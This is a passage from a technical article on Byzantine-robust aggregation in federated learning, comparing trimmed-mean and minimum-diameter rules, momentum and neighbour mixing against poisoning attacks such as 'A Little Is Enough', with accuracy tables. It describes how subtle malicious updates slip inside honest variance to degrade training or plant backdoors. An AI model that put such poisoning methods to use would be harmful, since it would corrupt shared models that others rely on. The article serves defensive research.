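Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg described an attack of this general kind in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). They found that limited changes to many parameters could disrupt training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. No defence existing at the time stopped the attack. In the same year, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published the Fall of Empires attack, which works because an aggregate can be close to the honest vectors and still point against the true gradient.

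Farhadkhani and colleagues attribute such failures to earlier proofs that rely on assumptions, such as noise vanishing during training, that often don't hold in practice. The guarantees for MDA and CWTM hold under these attacks, but they limit the error only to a multiple of the honest spread. In the example with a million parameters, MDA's guarantee allows an error of about 7.1, so an error of 2.5 is within it.

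### Different data gives an attacker more room

Suppose that the seven honest values in the first example contain no noise and differ only because the nodes have different data. Then no amount of sampling brings them closer together, and the same attack stops training at the same point.

Honest clients can have very different data. In the most extreme setting that Cambus and colleagues tested in 2025, each client had images of at most two of the ten handwritten digits. An honest client with only 3s and 7s sends gradients that would make the model worse at recognising the other eight digits. If a Byzantine client sends similar gradients, the server can't distinguish it from an honest client with unusual data.

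Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, quantify the effect for a trusted server. They introduced the coefficient $\kappa$, which compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest vectors. If the nodes compute exact gradients on all their data, the final parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\| \nabla \bar{\mathcal{L}}(\hat\theta) \|^2 \ \le\ 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T} ,$$

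where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible average loss, $L$ the smoothness constant and $T$ the number of steps. $G$ bounds the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their average, at any parameters.

The second term vanishes with longer training, but the first remains. For CWTM with 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, $\kappa$ is $4/9$, so the bound on the final gradient's length is $1.33\,G$, or 6.7 if $G = 5$. CWTM has the best possible $\kappa$, and the proven lower limit for any method also grows in proportion to $G$. No rule can therefore remove this error without more information about the nodes or their data.

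### Honest nodes that look like attackers

Differences in honest workers' data also cause the opposite problem, where a rule discards honest vectors because they are unusual. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this harms minorities, and they see a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness.

Suppose that 20 honest hospitals train a model together and the server sets $f = 2$ as a precaution. Two of the hospitals treat a rare disease, and one parameter $w$ affects only the predictions for those patients. These two hospitals send a gradient of $-1$ for $w$, and the other 18 send 0. The average is $-0.1$, so plain averaging would gradually increase $w$. CWTM drops both values of $-1$ in every round, as does MDA when applied to this coordinate alone. With either rule, $w$ never changes and the predictions for these patients never improve.

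By the quasi-unanimity lemma, every rule with a finite averaging constant must ignore the two hospitals that treat the disease when the other 18 vectors are identical. If a third hospital also treats it, CWTM keeps one of the three values of $-1$ and returns $-0.06$, while the honest average is $-0.15$. A smaller $f$ would preserve more of the minority's influence but protect against fewer attackers.

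Cambus and colleagues made a similar point in 2026. When all nodes have identically distributed data, a filter can remove Byzantine nodes as outliers. With heterogeneous data, model quality may drop if the filter also removes honest outliers. Overall accuracy may barely fall if the affected cases are rare.

### Larger batches and momentum

The simplest way to limit these attacks is to reduce sampling noise. In the million-parameter example, batches 100 times as large would reduce the length of the noise vector from 10 to 1. The same attack would then cause a bias of only 0.25, and the output would still point in the right direction. But larger batches require much more computation, even if they start small and grow during training, as in the algorithm by El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

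Momentum, the running average of a node's recent gradients, reduces the noise without larger batches. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the momentum is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

after enough rounds. For $\beta = 0.99$ this is $\sigma^2/199$. The noise in the example shrinks from 10 to 0.71 and the bias from 2.5 to 0.18, as if each batch were about 200 times as large. (This ignores the lag that momentum introduces.)

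Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both attacks from 2019 in the experiments where they found that resilient rules need momentum. Without momentum, *A Little Is Enough* was among the attacks that could seriously harm training. The study ran more than 1,500 configurations five times each, but included MDA only when there were few enough groups to search. Momentum alone may not be enough, because comparative gradient elimination, which isn't a resilient averaging rule, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

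Both methods reduce the noise but not the differences that come from the nodes' data. In the hospital example, less noise even makes the two minority hospitals easier to exclude, because the other 18 gradients then lie closer to 0 and the values near $-1$ stand out more. If those 18 gradients varied widely around 0, the aggregation would keep some of the values near $-1$.

### Mixing neighbouring vectors

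Allouah and colleagues add a step before aggregation to deal with heterogeneous data. In *nearest neighbour mixing*, the server does the following:

1. For each received vector, find the $n - f$ vectors closest to it, including the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of this group.
3. Apply CWTM or another rule to the $n$ resulting averages.

The averages are usually much closer together than the original vectors. This helps in the earlier example, where each of 100 honest nodes sends a vector with a single 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and a Byzantine node sends only zeros. CWTM alone returns the zero vector, which has an error of 0.1. With mixing, each vector becomes an average of 100 vectors that leaves out only one honest node, so nearly all of its entries are 0.01, as in the honest average. CWTM's error is then at most 0.01, however the server breaks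 ties.

Mixing helps little in one dimension, where CWTM already has the lowest possible worst-case error. On the nine values from the first example, mixing shrinks the range from 6 to 1.57, but CWTM's output only moves from 1.00 to between 0.89 and 1.06, depending on how a tie is broken. Mixing doesn't help the two hospitals either. Their values change from $-1$ to $-0.11$, the other 18 stay at 0, and CWTM still drops both hospitals' values.

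The worst-case theorem doesn't explain why mixing should improve CWTM. If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes it to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1) .$$

This is a large improvement for rules such as Krum and the geometric median, whose $\kappa$ remains near or above 1 even with few Byzantine nodes. But for CWTM with one Byzantine node among 101, the bound rises from 0.010 to 0.081. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that CWTM doesn't need mixing to reach the optimal order and suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the improvement in their experiments.

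These experiments used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very heterogeneous data from MNIST. The workers trained a small convolutional network for 800 steps with momentum ($\beta = 0.9$). Plain averaging without an attack reached 98.0% accuracy. CWTM's results under attack, averaged over five runs, were:

| Attack | CWTM alone (%) | CWTM after mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 76.2 | 79.0 |
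| Fall of Empires | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| Labels changed | 36.9 | 94.8 |
| Gradients reversed | 27.5 | 84.8 |
| Copying an honest worker | 89.8 | 96.0 |

Momentum wasn't enough to protect CWTM when the workers' data differed this much. Mixing raised its lowest accuracy from 27.5% to 79.0%, and the two attacks from 2019 then became the most damaging. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Allouah and colleagues didn't include MDA in this comparison.

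They also tested *bucketing*, which averages small random groups of vectors before aggregation. The lowest accuracy of bucketing with CWTM was 42.8%. Mixing takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations, so CWTM loses its speed advantage over rules that compare all pairs of vectors. Mixing also doesn't remove the error caused by differences in the data, and the bound on that error still grows with $G$.

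### Accuracy under attack

Other experiments are also small, with between 10 and 35 nodes. Yi and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on 5% of the images in FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. There were 35 clients, 14 of them Byzantine, and all had identically distributed data. Their rule, shown in the last column, uses a vote among the clients:

| Attack | Plain mean (%) | CWTM (%) | Two candidates and a vote (%) |
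|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Empires | 79 | 5 | 74 |
| Scaled variance, related to *A Little Is Enough* | 32 | 5 | 76 |
| Labels changed | 56 | 51 | 74 |
| Gradients reversed | 4 | 39 | 62 |
| Random vectors | 79 | 55 | 76 |
| Omniscient attack | 0 | 2 | 79 |

Under the first two attacks, the plain mean was more accurate than CWTM, as expected if the false vectors lie within the honest spread. The conditions were hard for CWTM because 40% of the clients were Byzantine, each batch had only three examples, and the clients used no momentum.

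Yi and colleagues designed their rule in response to the trade-off between sneak and siege attacks. The server computes one candidate model from the vectors inside a compact cluster and another from those outside one. Each client tests both on new data and votes for the one with the lower loss. The server offers only two candidates because honest clients might split their votes among more. The vote gives the server information that the vectors don't contain, but Yi and colleagues leave a theoretical guarantee for future work.

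In the 2025 experiments by Cambus and colleagues, with ten clients and reversed gradients, the accuracies for a three-layer network on MNIST were:

| Setting | MDA | Geometric median of the minimum-diameter group | Box algorithm for the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, one Byzantine client, similar data | over 91% | over 91% | over 91% |
| Server, two Byzantine clients, at most two digits per client | did not converge | above 57%, unstable | 57% |
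| No server, one Byzantine client, slightly different data | did not converge | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| No server, two Byzantine clients, slightly different data | did not converge | 65%, unstable | 62% |

Cambus and colleagues summarise the results for one Byzantine client by saying that the box algorithm can exceed 78% in all settings. But they report that methods based on the mean and the geometric median both failed without a server when each client had at most two digits.

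MDA's failures without a server may not be entirely due to the rule. Some clients' models learned well and others didn't, which suggests the models drifted apart. By Cambus and colleagues' description, the clients ran agreement on their gradients but not on their parameters, although the algorithm by El-Mhamdi and colleagues requires agreement on parameters. With a server, where the models can't drift apart, MDA did as well as the other two rules against one Byzantine client. It also reached over 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with thousands of parameters.

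More recent work still uses systems of about this size. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested 25 clients with six kinds of attack at once. Every rule in the comparison lost accuracy as the data differed more from client to client, and again when the number of Byzantine clients rose from 6 to 12.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests the trimmed mean over 60 rounds with 20 clients that have different data. Five of the clients are Byzantine, and the trimming fraction of 30% exceeds their 25% share. The attack is fairly conspicuous, since the Byzantine clients reverse their updates and double the length. But one version of the method also adds random noise to the updates to protect privacy, which widens the spread in which a subtler attack could hide. The study emphasises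 the F1 score for the rarer class, which combines the share of rare cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy can be misleading because, if 5% of payments are fraudulent, a model that never predicts fraud is 95% accurate.
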